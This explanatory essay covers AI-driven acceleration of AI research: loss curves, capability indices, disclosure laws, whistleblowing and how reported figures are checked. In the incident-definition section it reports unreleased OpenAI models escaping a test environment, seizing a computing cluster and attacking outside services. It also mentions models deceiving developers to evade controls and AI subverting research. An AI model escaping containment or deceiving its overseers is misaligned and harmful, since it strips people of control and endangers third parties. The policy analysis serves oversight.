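All of these paces are consistent with METR's analyses and intervals, yet they imply that researchers are anywhere from slightly faster to 21 times as fast. The estimates also depend on the assumption about experimental compute. If Anthropic's experimental compute had doubled relative to its old trend, the labour that Cotra's second step requires would fall by half, from 4–9 times to 2–4.5 times. METR's finding about training compute does not show whether this happened, because a company can keep its training runs on trend while it buys many more chips for experiments. If researchers can do little without more experiments, however, they would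 need to be even faster than Cotra estimates.

### What pretraining loss measures

OpenAI's data avoid some of these difficulties because they measure models after pretraining but before reinforcement learning. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. The loss is 0.22 if that probability was 80% and 1.39 if it was 25%. Pretraining loss is the average over a large amount of text that the model was not trained on.

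Researchers also call this average "log-perplexity", because perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model with a loss of 0.69 has a perplexity of 2, which means its predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most modern AI techniques draw on intelligence gained from learning to predict text. Loss would then track the source of that intelligence rather than one of its uses. Pachocki admits that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gives competitors a clearer view of its position, but considers shared safety measures more urgent. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on part of OpenAI's code that it had kept out of their training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives several of the values. The table's last column converts them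 into the typical probability that the model gives to the correct token, assuming the losses use natural logarithms and are averaged over tokens.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

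*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the series, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The fall from GPT-4's level to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the old rate and less than one at the new rate. If the new rate continued, a company with a model at 0.76 would reach OpenAI's range of 0.68–0.70 in about five or six months.

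The estimated sevenfold speed-up could be anywhere from about four to ten times, depending on how METR fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). It also doesn't mean that research went seven times as fast. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past training runs, predict that loss approaches a floor, so each further tenfold increase in effective compute lowers it by less than the one before. A steady rate of research should therefore make the curve flatten, which makes the steep fall of 2026 more striking. But converting the fall into effective compute requires knowing the floor. If the part of the loss above the floor shrinks in proportion to effective compute^−0.1, going from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 17 times as much effective compute with a floor of 0.3, and about 95 times as much with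 a floor of 0.5.

The series may also contain errors. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict. But that change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it cannot by itself explain a break in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Ord also pointed out that newer models train on more code, which would lower their loss on code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested open-weight models on web pages, code and other text, and found that the three sets of results agreed closely, so OpenAI's choice to test on code may not matter much.

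### A backlog of research at OpenAI

A more ordinary explanation starts with OpenAI's work before 2026. Its models' loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all of its progress in that time came from reasoning models and more reinforcement learning, except for GPT-4.5, which was simply a bigger model.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model codenamed Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and it appeared in about March 2026, close to the break in METR's chart. gw estimates that another five or six months passed before the model behind GPT-6.2 Astra. The largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI had time to apply the accumulated ideas and then scale up in several overlapping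 runs. People could have done all of this research at an ordinary speed. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but thinks any explanation that credits AI should have to beat it.

If gw is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide to the pace of research than either of METR's two lines. Loss fell by about 0.04 a year from GPT-4, released in March 2023, to the model with a loss of 0.76 in the autumn of 2026. That is roughly twice the rate of METR's flat line and a quarter that of its steep one.

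If gw's backlog explanation is right, the loss curve should flatten in 2027 once OpenAI has used up the delayed ideas and the extra compute, whereas loss should keep falling quickly if AI is speeding up the research. OpenAI's newest internal model already has a much lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, but it could belong to the same series of larger runs. Pachocki expects that 2027 could bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining, which would count against gw's explanation if it happened without another large increase in compute.

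### Kaplan's case against relying on loss

Pachocki proposed that companies set common limits, based partly on loss, and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. This would make it an early indicator for outsiders, since a company knows the loss before starting reinforcement learning and well before releasing anything. Loss also has no maximum score for models to reach, unlike benchmarks.

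*Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) summarises three drawbacks that Kaplan sees in using loss as a limit. Loss barely reflects the gains from reinforcement learning. Companies can change it by how they organise training or format the test. A limit on loss would also push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

Kaplan's examples of the first drawback compare loss with scores on the AECI:

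| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 scores 12 points lower than o3 despite having a clearly lower loss. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet from 2024 and 2025 had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

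Ivanov estimated how much models improve without a change in loss. Among 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, models with the same loss gained 6.9 ECI points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved. If the leading companies' models follow the same pattern, a strict limit on loss could at most halve the pace of progress, and an observer who tracked only loss would miss about half of the progress. In Ivanov's extreme example of how loss can mislead, a model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity, because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero.

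### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's curve runs from Claude 1, in 2023, to three internal models from the second half of 2026. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that observers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights, because each company measures loss on its own data. METR wrote in an update to its November analysis that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's had been fairly flat. Anthropic's internal model from November brought another large drop, according to 机器之心.

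This comparison supports gw up to a point. OpenAI, which had paused its progress in pretraining, shows the sharper break, as expected if a backlog was the main cause. But a backlog at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's loss also fell faster. Late reasoning training can't explain it either, because large-scale reinforcement learning hardly changes loss. Both companies had some other reason to improve their pretraining in 2026, which could be help from AI, more compute for experiments, or renewed interest in pretraining across the industry.

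### Why loss and capability scores disagree

If OpenAI's base models suddenly began to improve several times faster, its capability scores should probably have started rising faster too. On 5 December, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich pointed out that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break at that time. They offered an explanation in a short research note. METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

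METR thinks a model's score depends on how well it predicts each token and on how well it uses many tokens together, for example by working through a problem step by step. In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's models learned to make much better use of long reasoning while their loss stayed almost flat. In 2026, their loss fell quickly. If the gains from longer reasoning slowed at about the same time, the index could have kept rising in a straight line throughout. Techkoll stresses that METR presents this explanation only as a possibility.

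Researchers could test it by limiting how many tokens each model may use on a benchmark. Scores should follow loss closely and show a break in early 2026 when answers are very short, but the break should be much weaker when answers are long. If neither showed a break, the fall in loss might matter less for useful abilities than Pachocki believes.

The note implies that a steady index can hide a sharp change in one part of the research, and that such a change need not speed up the whole. Someone tracking only loss would have raised an alarm in 2026 but missed the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. The ECI reflected the 2024 change but gave no cause for alarm in 2026.

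### Attributing a speed-up to AI

Each explanation for faster progress predicts a different combination of changes in loss and capability scores, and each fits some of the evidence badly.

| Explanation | Expected change in loss | Expected change in capability scores | Evidence that fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training arrived late | Hardly any | A lasting faster rise | Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026 |
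| One unusually large model | A single drop | A single jump | Anthropic's later internal models kept improving quickly |
| Delayed research landed together | A fast fall that ends | A burst that ends | Anthropic had no comparable pause in pretraining |
| AI is speeding up the research | A fast fall that continues | A faster rise that continues | The indices show no break when OpenAI's loss began to fall |

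More than one explanation may be true, in which case even a company with perfect records could not give a single correct figure for AI's share of the speedup. Suppose new staff alone would make research 1.2 times as fast, AI alone would make it 1.6 times as fast, and the two effects multiply to give 1.92. If AI is counted first, it adds 0.6, or 65% of the total increase of 0.92. If the new staff are counted first, AI raises the pace from 1.2 to 1.92, which is 78% of the increase. Both figures are correct, so when METR puts AI's share at about 80% and a critic puts it below half, part of the gap may come from their different starting points.

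Anthropic's speed-up suggests that the feedback loop between AI and AI research is more likely to sustain itself, whether or not AI caused the speed-up. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides this loop into three links: better models do more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. If AI caused the speed-up, the first link is much stronger than Davidson had thought. If it did not, the same research effort must have produced more progress than before, so the third link is stronger. Davidson considers the evidence far from overwhelming and still thinks that a shortage of compute for experiments could slow the loop later.

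Davidson's argument does not hold if other inputs, such as hiring or experimental compute, also began to grow much faster. This may well have happened at Anthropic. Two of the researchers METR quoted named hiring as a main cause, and the company's spending on compute more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026. The public does not know how much of that compute went to experiments, though Anthropic does.

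## Disclosure laws, confidential reporting and whistleblowers

Almost nothing in US law requires Anthropic to disclose how it divides its compute, or any company to disclose how much of its research is done by AI. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, as has the European Union with its AI Act, but these laws deal mainly with catastrophes, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. A company whose research pace had doubled could probably comply with all three state laws without telling anyone about the change.

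### Who must report, and how fast

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers any company that has trained or begun to train a frontier model, defined as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most duties fall on large developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

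A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and a report on each frontier model it releases. It must also report critical safety incidents and send summaries to the state of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage, and in which a frontier model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

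New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless legislators replaced its text with California's (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The compromise adopted much of the California law but kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours instead of 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can also write rules under the Act (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), so New York may be able to require more from companies without a new law. The office opened its registration portal on 10 November (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney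 General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Its disclosure and whistleblower rules also start on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and be audited start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than that counts as a systemic risk unless its provider shows otherwise. The provider must notify the European Commission, assess the risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. The European and Californian rules overlap enough that one document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, serves both.

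| Law | Status in December 2026 | Compute threshold | Deadline for reporting incidents | Who receives the reports | Does internal use count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | 10²⁶ | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a public safety agency in the 24-hour cases | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | 10²⁶ | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Yes, in frameworks and incident reports |
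| EU AI Act and code | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | 10²⁵ | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | The Commission's AI Office | Uncertain if it takes place outside the EU |

California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so the public will see little of them. From January 2027, California will publish a yearly summary of incidents without naming companies.

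### Use inside the company

SB 53 requires a report on a new model only when the company "deploys" it, which means making it available to third parties. Handing it to an outside evaluator doesn't count. A company can therefore spend months using a model for research without publishing anything about it.

Three other duties do cover internal use. The published framework must explain how the company manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Incident reports must state whether internal use was involved. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

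These summaries are the closest thing in state law to regular reporting on research automation, but SB 53 does not require them to include any particular figures. A company could report that a model is unlikely to escape control and leave out that the model now does half the company's research. Even a full report could come late. If a company began using a stronger model the day after it filed, the state might not hear about it for three months, and the model might already be public by then.

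The definition of an incident is narrow too. Three of the four kinds in SB 53 require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, concludes that neither SB 53 nor New York's law would have required OpenAI to disclose this. Nobody died, and a company could argue that breaking out of a test environment isn't deception.

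The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's attorney general can seek at most $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spent on compute every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law sets no minimum standard for frameworks, so a company could write that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant.

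SB 53 covers automated research indirectly, because it requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. Chan and colleagues list several company policies that already contain thresholds for automated research. Anthropic's, for example, refers to compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. OpenAI's threshold is a model that helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would have in 2024. If a company includes such a threshold in its framework and then ignores it, California could fine the company. But the company can change the framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

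### Models that fall below the threshold

Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which exposed a gap in the state laws. A company that has ever trained a model above that threshold remains covered, but most of its duties apply only to models above it. The table shows what SB 53 requires of a large developer for three models.

| Duty under SB 53 | Released model above 10²⁶ | Internal model above 10²⁶ | Internal model below 10²⁶ |
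|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a report on the model | Yes | No | No |
| Summarise any assessment of risks from internal use | Yes | Yes | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes | Encouraged, not required |
| Protect safety staff who report catastrophic dangers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row differs because the whistleblower chapter refers to "foundation models" of any size, as long as the developer has trained at least one frontier model. The drafters could have applied the other duties in the same way. That would suit research automation better than a threshold for each model, because self-acceleration happens to a company's research as a whole. A company might use one large model to write code, several small ones to grade the results, and a medium-sized one to choose experiments.

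California has made its threshold hard to change. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, earlier versions of the bill covered some models below the compute threshold and let the attorney general adjust which developers it applied to. Legislators removed both provisions to address opponents' concerns. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature can ignore them. The first recommendations are due four weeks after Anthropic's disclosure, so the disclosure may come too late to influence them.

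The European Commission has more room to act, because it can designate a model as a systemic risk even if the model falls below 10²⁵ operations. But Toner and colleagues warn that the AI Act may not reach a model that a company uses only internally and outside the EU. For example, a company in San Francisco could train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and reserve it for its own researchers. The model would exceed the European threshold but might be outside the EU's jurisdiction. California would have jurisdiction, but the model would fall below the state's threshold, so the company might not have to report it to either government.

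Lowering California's threshold to 10²⁵, as Anthropic proposes, would cover this model and bring the state more reports about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But it would provide no more information about whether people or AI systems were doing the research, which is needed to detect self-acceleration. Toner and colleagues found in January 2026 that the early mandates did not focus on indicators of research automation, and the Institute for Progress found much the same after New York had finished its law.

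### Federal law, bills and subpoenas

By December 2026, Congress had passed no comparable law. The Institute for Progress describes three bills that would apply to internal models. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, largely follows SB 53 and would require confidential summaries to the Department of Commerce and incident reports within 72 hours. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act was introduced in May 2025. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, is the only one described as mentioning research automation. It would require a report when an internal model, "when unprompted", has shown that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research.

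That wording could exclude the most likely cases. At Anthropic and OpenAI, people usually tell agents what to work on, so an acceleration in which staff direct thousands of agents might never involve an unprompted model. If a court ignored the word "unprompted", companies would file a report for nearly every model, since most leading models can now speed up some AI research, and they would not have to state how much research had sped up. Two figures measured the same way every quarter would be more useful: the share of research work at each level of automation, and the rate at which internal models improve.

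The federal government may not need a new law to get such figures. Toner and colleagues point to the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to require reports on large training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A new president can revoke any such order, which is a serious weakness in a system meant to compare figures over many years.

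Congressional committees can also subpoena company records. A committee could demand the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, such as the analysis behind its estimate of how much AI had contributed. But a subpoena requires a political majority, a company may contest it for months, and it yields a single batch of records instead of a continuing series. Committees also leak, and members may want the documents to embarrass a company. Subpoenas would be most useful as a backup when a company refuses to explain a sharp change in its published figures.

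Informal requests are faster. Some participants with government experience at the CSET workshop praised companies' willingness to share information with agencies. They worried that legal duties would let company lawyers control what staff could tell officials, and that a statute would lock in measures that soon went out of date. Congress could reduce the risk of outdated measures by requiring reports but letting an agency update what they contain. Lawyers' control is harder to avoid, but a company that shares information voluntarily can also stop when the figures become alarming.

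### How much the public should see

The Institute for Progress wants companies to publish most of what they know about research automation. This includes how much compute they use on experiments designed by AI and by people, how often people intervene in AI's work, how far internal models are ahead of released ones, and how much each source of progress contributes. It wants these disclosures to be voluntary, and thinks legal duties should cover risk management, incidents, whistleblowers and the documents that describe how a model should behave.

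In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that it and other companies should be required to track their progress toward recursive self-improvement publicly. Its earlier proposal for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), would put more limits on what the public sees. Companies would publish how they track that progress, with redactions for trade secrets and security, and would share "appropriate" measurements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models. Assessors certified by CAISI would review the measurements periodically. People outside government might therefore learn that a company measures its acceleration without learning the result.

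The plan would also replace state laws on the same risks. It would require companies to report incidents "involving deployed models", which could be narrower than SB 53's requirement if Congress defined deployment as release to outsiders. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the blueprint's duties must happen in sequence and have prerequisites it doesn't state. CAISI would need staff, methods and certified assessors before companies could send it comparable figures. If Congress cancelled the state laws first, companies could report less than they do now for a year or two. OpenAI says it will keep supporting state laws until Congress acts (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

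Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further in a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside companies and government power to block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. To enforce that wait, officials would need to know when the company finished the model and when its researchers started using it. Those two dates would also let officials measure the release lag directly. No state law now requires a company to report either date.

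Companies have a good case for keeping some information secret, such as their compute multipliers or a detailed list of what AI agents may do without approval, since such a list could help an attacker. But the Institute for Progress argues that leading companies in the United States and China probably already understand most of the general technical measurements, so publishing those would not help rivals much.

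Publication could also intensify competition. If one company announced that its research had doubled in speed, others might cut safety work to catch up, and foreign governments might put more money into their own programmes. OpenAI's blueprint argues the opposite, that a lack of shared measurements could intensify competition because each company fears the worst about the others. Either could happen. Delaying publication would reduce the risk of spurring rivals, since they would not learn of a lead while it was new, but it would also give the public less warning.

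Publishing figures, rather than reporting them confidentially, lets anyone find mistakes in them. For example, the LessWrong writers who reanalysed METR's chart of Anthropic's progress raised objections that a small government office might never have thought of. The public also has its own claim to the information, since an acceleration could affect people's jobs and safety, and voters can't judge how their government responds if they don't know it is happening.

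The table applies these considerations to each kind of information. The allocations are judgments, and they assume that some government body can protect and understand the data.

| Information | Who should receive it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Risk frameworks and rules for model behaviour | The public | They reveal few trade secrets, and outsiders can hold a company to them |
| Share of research done by AI, on a common scale | The public, every quarter | It shows the trend without revealing methods |
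| Test scores of internal models and dates of first use | Government at once, the public after about three months | An immediate announcement could spur rivals |
| Division of compute | Government in full, the public as an industry total | Exact figures reveal strategy |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Government | It reveals strategy, and staff may answer more honestly in confidence |
| What AI may do without approval | The public in outline, an auditor in detail | Details could help attackers |
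| Compute multipliers and the methods behind them | An auditor on company premises, with only the overall rate going to government | Rivals could copy them |
| Safety incidents | Government within days, the public once the company has fixed the weakness | Early details could help attackers |

The second and third rows matter most for warning. Together they would show whether AI was doing more of the research and whether models were improving faster, but would not prove that one caused the other.

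### Confidential reports and industry totals

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the more sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Their candidates are AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, the division of compute, and compute's share of research spending. National statistics offices similarly publish figures for an industry but not for each firm.

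Combined figures protect confidentiality less well when only a few companies report. Suppose three companies report the share of their compute that AI agents use for research, and the published average is 12%. A company whose own figure is 6% can work out that the other two average 15%. With only two companies, each could work out the other's exact figure.

A total can also hide the event the system is meant to detect. Suppose five companies of equal size each use 5% of their compute this way, and one of them raises its share to 25%. The average rises only to 9%, the same as if all five had raised their shares to 9%. The agency therefore needs each company's figures even if it publishes only the average. It could also publish the highest figure without the company's name, though rivals and journalists would probably guess whose it was.

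Companies could instead publish changes without absolute amounts. OpenAI did this when it described how new security restrictions affected reinforcement learning in August 2026. In one week, the computing power allocated to its strongest class of models fell by 59.2%, and the amount allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up about 85% of the decline. These figures reveal more than they seem to. Let *A* be the original allocation to the strongest class and *B* the allocation to the rest:

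0.172 × *B* = 0.85 × 0.592 × *A*, so *B* ≈ 2.9 × *A*

The strongest class therefore had about a quarter of the computing power in the analysed workloads before the change. OpenAI never stated this share, though it may not have minded revealing it. A company that publishes percentage changes should expect competitors to make the same calculation. Outsiders can also use such figures as evidence of a company's priorities, even when it keeps its totals secret.

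Confidential reports help only if they reach someone who understands them. California's reports go to an emergency agency, and New York's go to a financial regulator. SB 53 lets California share incident reports with the federal government and other agencies within the state, but it doesn't require anyone to compare them with New York's. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states use a secure platform that financial regulators already share. This would make it easier to notice if a company reported rapid automation to one state but said little about it to another. SB 53 also limits access to reports on internal use to officials with a specific need to know, which protects trade secrets but could keep the reports from the few officials able to interpret them.

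### What whistleblowers may say, and to whom

Employees can tell the authorities what a company chose to leave out of its formal reports. But as Toner and colleagues note, most existing whistleblower protection covers reports of illegal conduct, and it is not illegal for a company's AI systems to speed up its research.

SB 53 protects reports about more than illegal conduct, but only from employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act's rules for developers. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The Act's whistleblower chapter doesn't protect disclosures to the press.

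An employee can sue if the company retaliates. Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. A large developer must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the employee on its investigation every month. Each quarter, it must share the reports with its directors and officers, except any accused of wrongdoing.

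These rules often don't cover the people most likely to notice self-acceleration. A pretraining researcher who sees that AI systems found most of the last quarter's improvements may have no responsibility for safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law protects that researcher for reporting a violation of the law, but faster research doesn't violate the law. Even a member of the safety team would have to connect the acceleration to a specific danger, which would be hard because early evidence is likely to be vague.

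New York's final law has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState, and the list of contents in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* includes no section on them. Illinois has both whistleblower protections and confidential reporting channels, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes. The 2025 federal bill would protect reports of legal violations, security vulnerabilities, and dangers to public safety or national security.

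A reporting duty would help whistleblowers even if Congress never passed that bill. If a company had to report the share of its research that was automated, a false figure would break the law, and existing protections for reporting illegal conduct would usually cover an employee who exposed it. The employee would not have to show that the acceleration was dangerous. California already bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and legislators could extend the ban to statements about research automation.

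### When fewer people know

Whistleblowing depends on how many people know. Chan and colleagues warn that automation could leave decisions about dangerous capabilities to a handful of people, with few checks on them from inside or outside the company. A simple calculation shows what this could do to warnings. If *n* people know about an acceleration and each has an independent probability *p* of reporting it, then

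chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| People who know | Each has a 1% chance of reporting | Each has a 0.5% chance of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 87% | 63% |
| 50 | 39% | 22% |
| 20 | 18% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 2% |

If a company went from 200 informed researchers to 20, the chance of a report would fall from 87% to 18%. It could fall further, to about 10%, because each person may also become less willing to speak. An anonymous report offers little protection when only 20 people could have written it, and the researchers who remain may be the most senior and hold the most valuable shares. All these figures are probably too high because they assume that each person decides independently, when colleagues influence one another and often stay silent together. However, employees who lose their jobs to automation may feel freer to talk, at least about what they saw before they left.

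A law could keep more people informed by requiring a company to tell its board and its whole safety team when research automation passes a set level. It could protect contractors and former employees as well as current staff. It could also preserve the records that automation produces. Chan and colleagues point out that AI agents leave far more detailed logs than people do, and that companies can monitor agents continuously in ways that employees would not accept. SB 53 already requires companies to keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years. If the same rule applied to agents' logs and to approvals of large training runs, a single whistleblower could tell investigators which records to ask for without copying any of them.

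## How reported figures can be checked

Agents' logs can reveal a false figure only if somebody checks the figure against them. Companies have reasons to overstate or understate research automation in what they report, depending on the audience.

### Why a company might misreport

Investors like signs of a technical lead, so a company preparing to sell shares has a reason to make its automation look greater. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic invited METR to examine its data while preparing what could be the largest public sale of shares ever. Without stating anything false, a company in this position could count AI-written code that people later threw away, quote its heaviest users or choose its best month. The reported level of automation would then be too high, and the trend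 would be too steep if the company began doing this shortly before the sale.

A regulator gives the company the opposite incentive. Suppose a law imposed new duties on a company once AI led half of its research, with "led" defined as level 4 or above on Epoch AI's scale. A company at 52% could have engineers approve a few more steps in some projects, which would move 5 percentage points of its work down to level 3, where AI works under close direction. It would then report 47%, although its research ran as fast as before. Observers might become suspicious if the figures were repeatedly just below the threshold, or if work moved down the scale while models were improving.

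A company can also change the measure, which was one of Kaplan's objections to setting limits on pretraining loss. Some changes are legitimate, because tests and job categories go out of date. Regulators could require companies to report the old and new measures side by side for a few quarters. If AI's share were 40% on the old definition and 30% on the new one in the same quarter, readers would know that the 10-point drop came from the change in definition.

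Wording matters most near a threshold, such as the twofold speed-up that Anthropic treats as an early warning. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2", but according to Brinsa, METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic may have chosen its words in good faith, since in the private version it judged its central estimate more likely to be too high than too low.

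### What METR could see and what it could publish

METR's high-access assessment gave outsiders a way to look beyond such wording. METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic controlled the evidence and could decline individual requests for data. Brinsa writes that the access still exceeded METR's expectations. METR did not ask to test the unreleased models itself, but it learned when each model became available to most employees. It could therefore place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as public ones.

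Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published assessment. In return, METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended significantly on it. METR stated its main conclusions freely, reported that most of its most informative evidence had been removed, and listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing their contents. Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz points out, so readers can't check METR's view that there is no obvious obstacle to further acceleration.

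METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, which removes one conflict of interest. But companies supply access and free use of their models, and METR still needs them to grant that access again.

Two weeks before the assessment ended, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced closer access for a METR team and set conditions for evaluators, including that they hold no shares in the company they assess. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR team's risk analysis but can require redactions. Evaluators who can search a company's systems themselves depend less on which files its staff send them. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal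 AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face stresses that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

### What a reader can infer from hidden evidence

According to METR's assessment, most of a team of outsiders who looked at Anthropic's data believed that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. This belief rests largely on unpublished material, so readers cannot tell how strong each piece of that evidence was, whether other experts would interpret it the same way, or how far a new explanation should change the conclusion. METR noted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

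Benchmark scores reveal far fewer trade secrets than evidence about causes does, so the redactions also leave the public with better evidence that Anthropic sped up than of why it did.

Other subjects seem easier to discuss openly. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk that their internal AI agents would operate outside human control. The companies withheld nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

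A selective supply of data could have changed METR's conclusion about acceleration, though redaction could not have. METR acknowledged in 2025 that its review practices would not withstand a developer who tried to game them. In a pilot review that year, METR asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on. A company hiding contrary evidence would then have to lie in writing, which is riskier than staying silent. METR could not publish the answers at the time.

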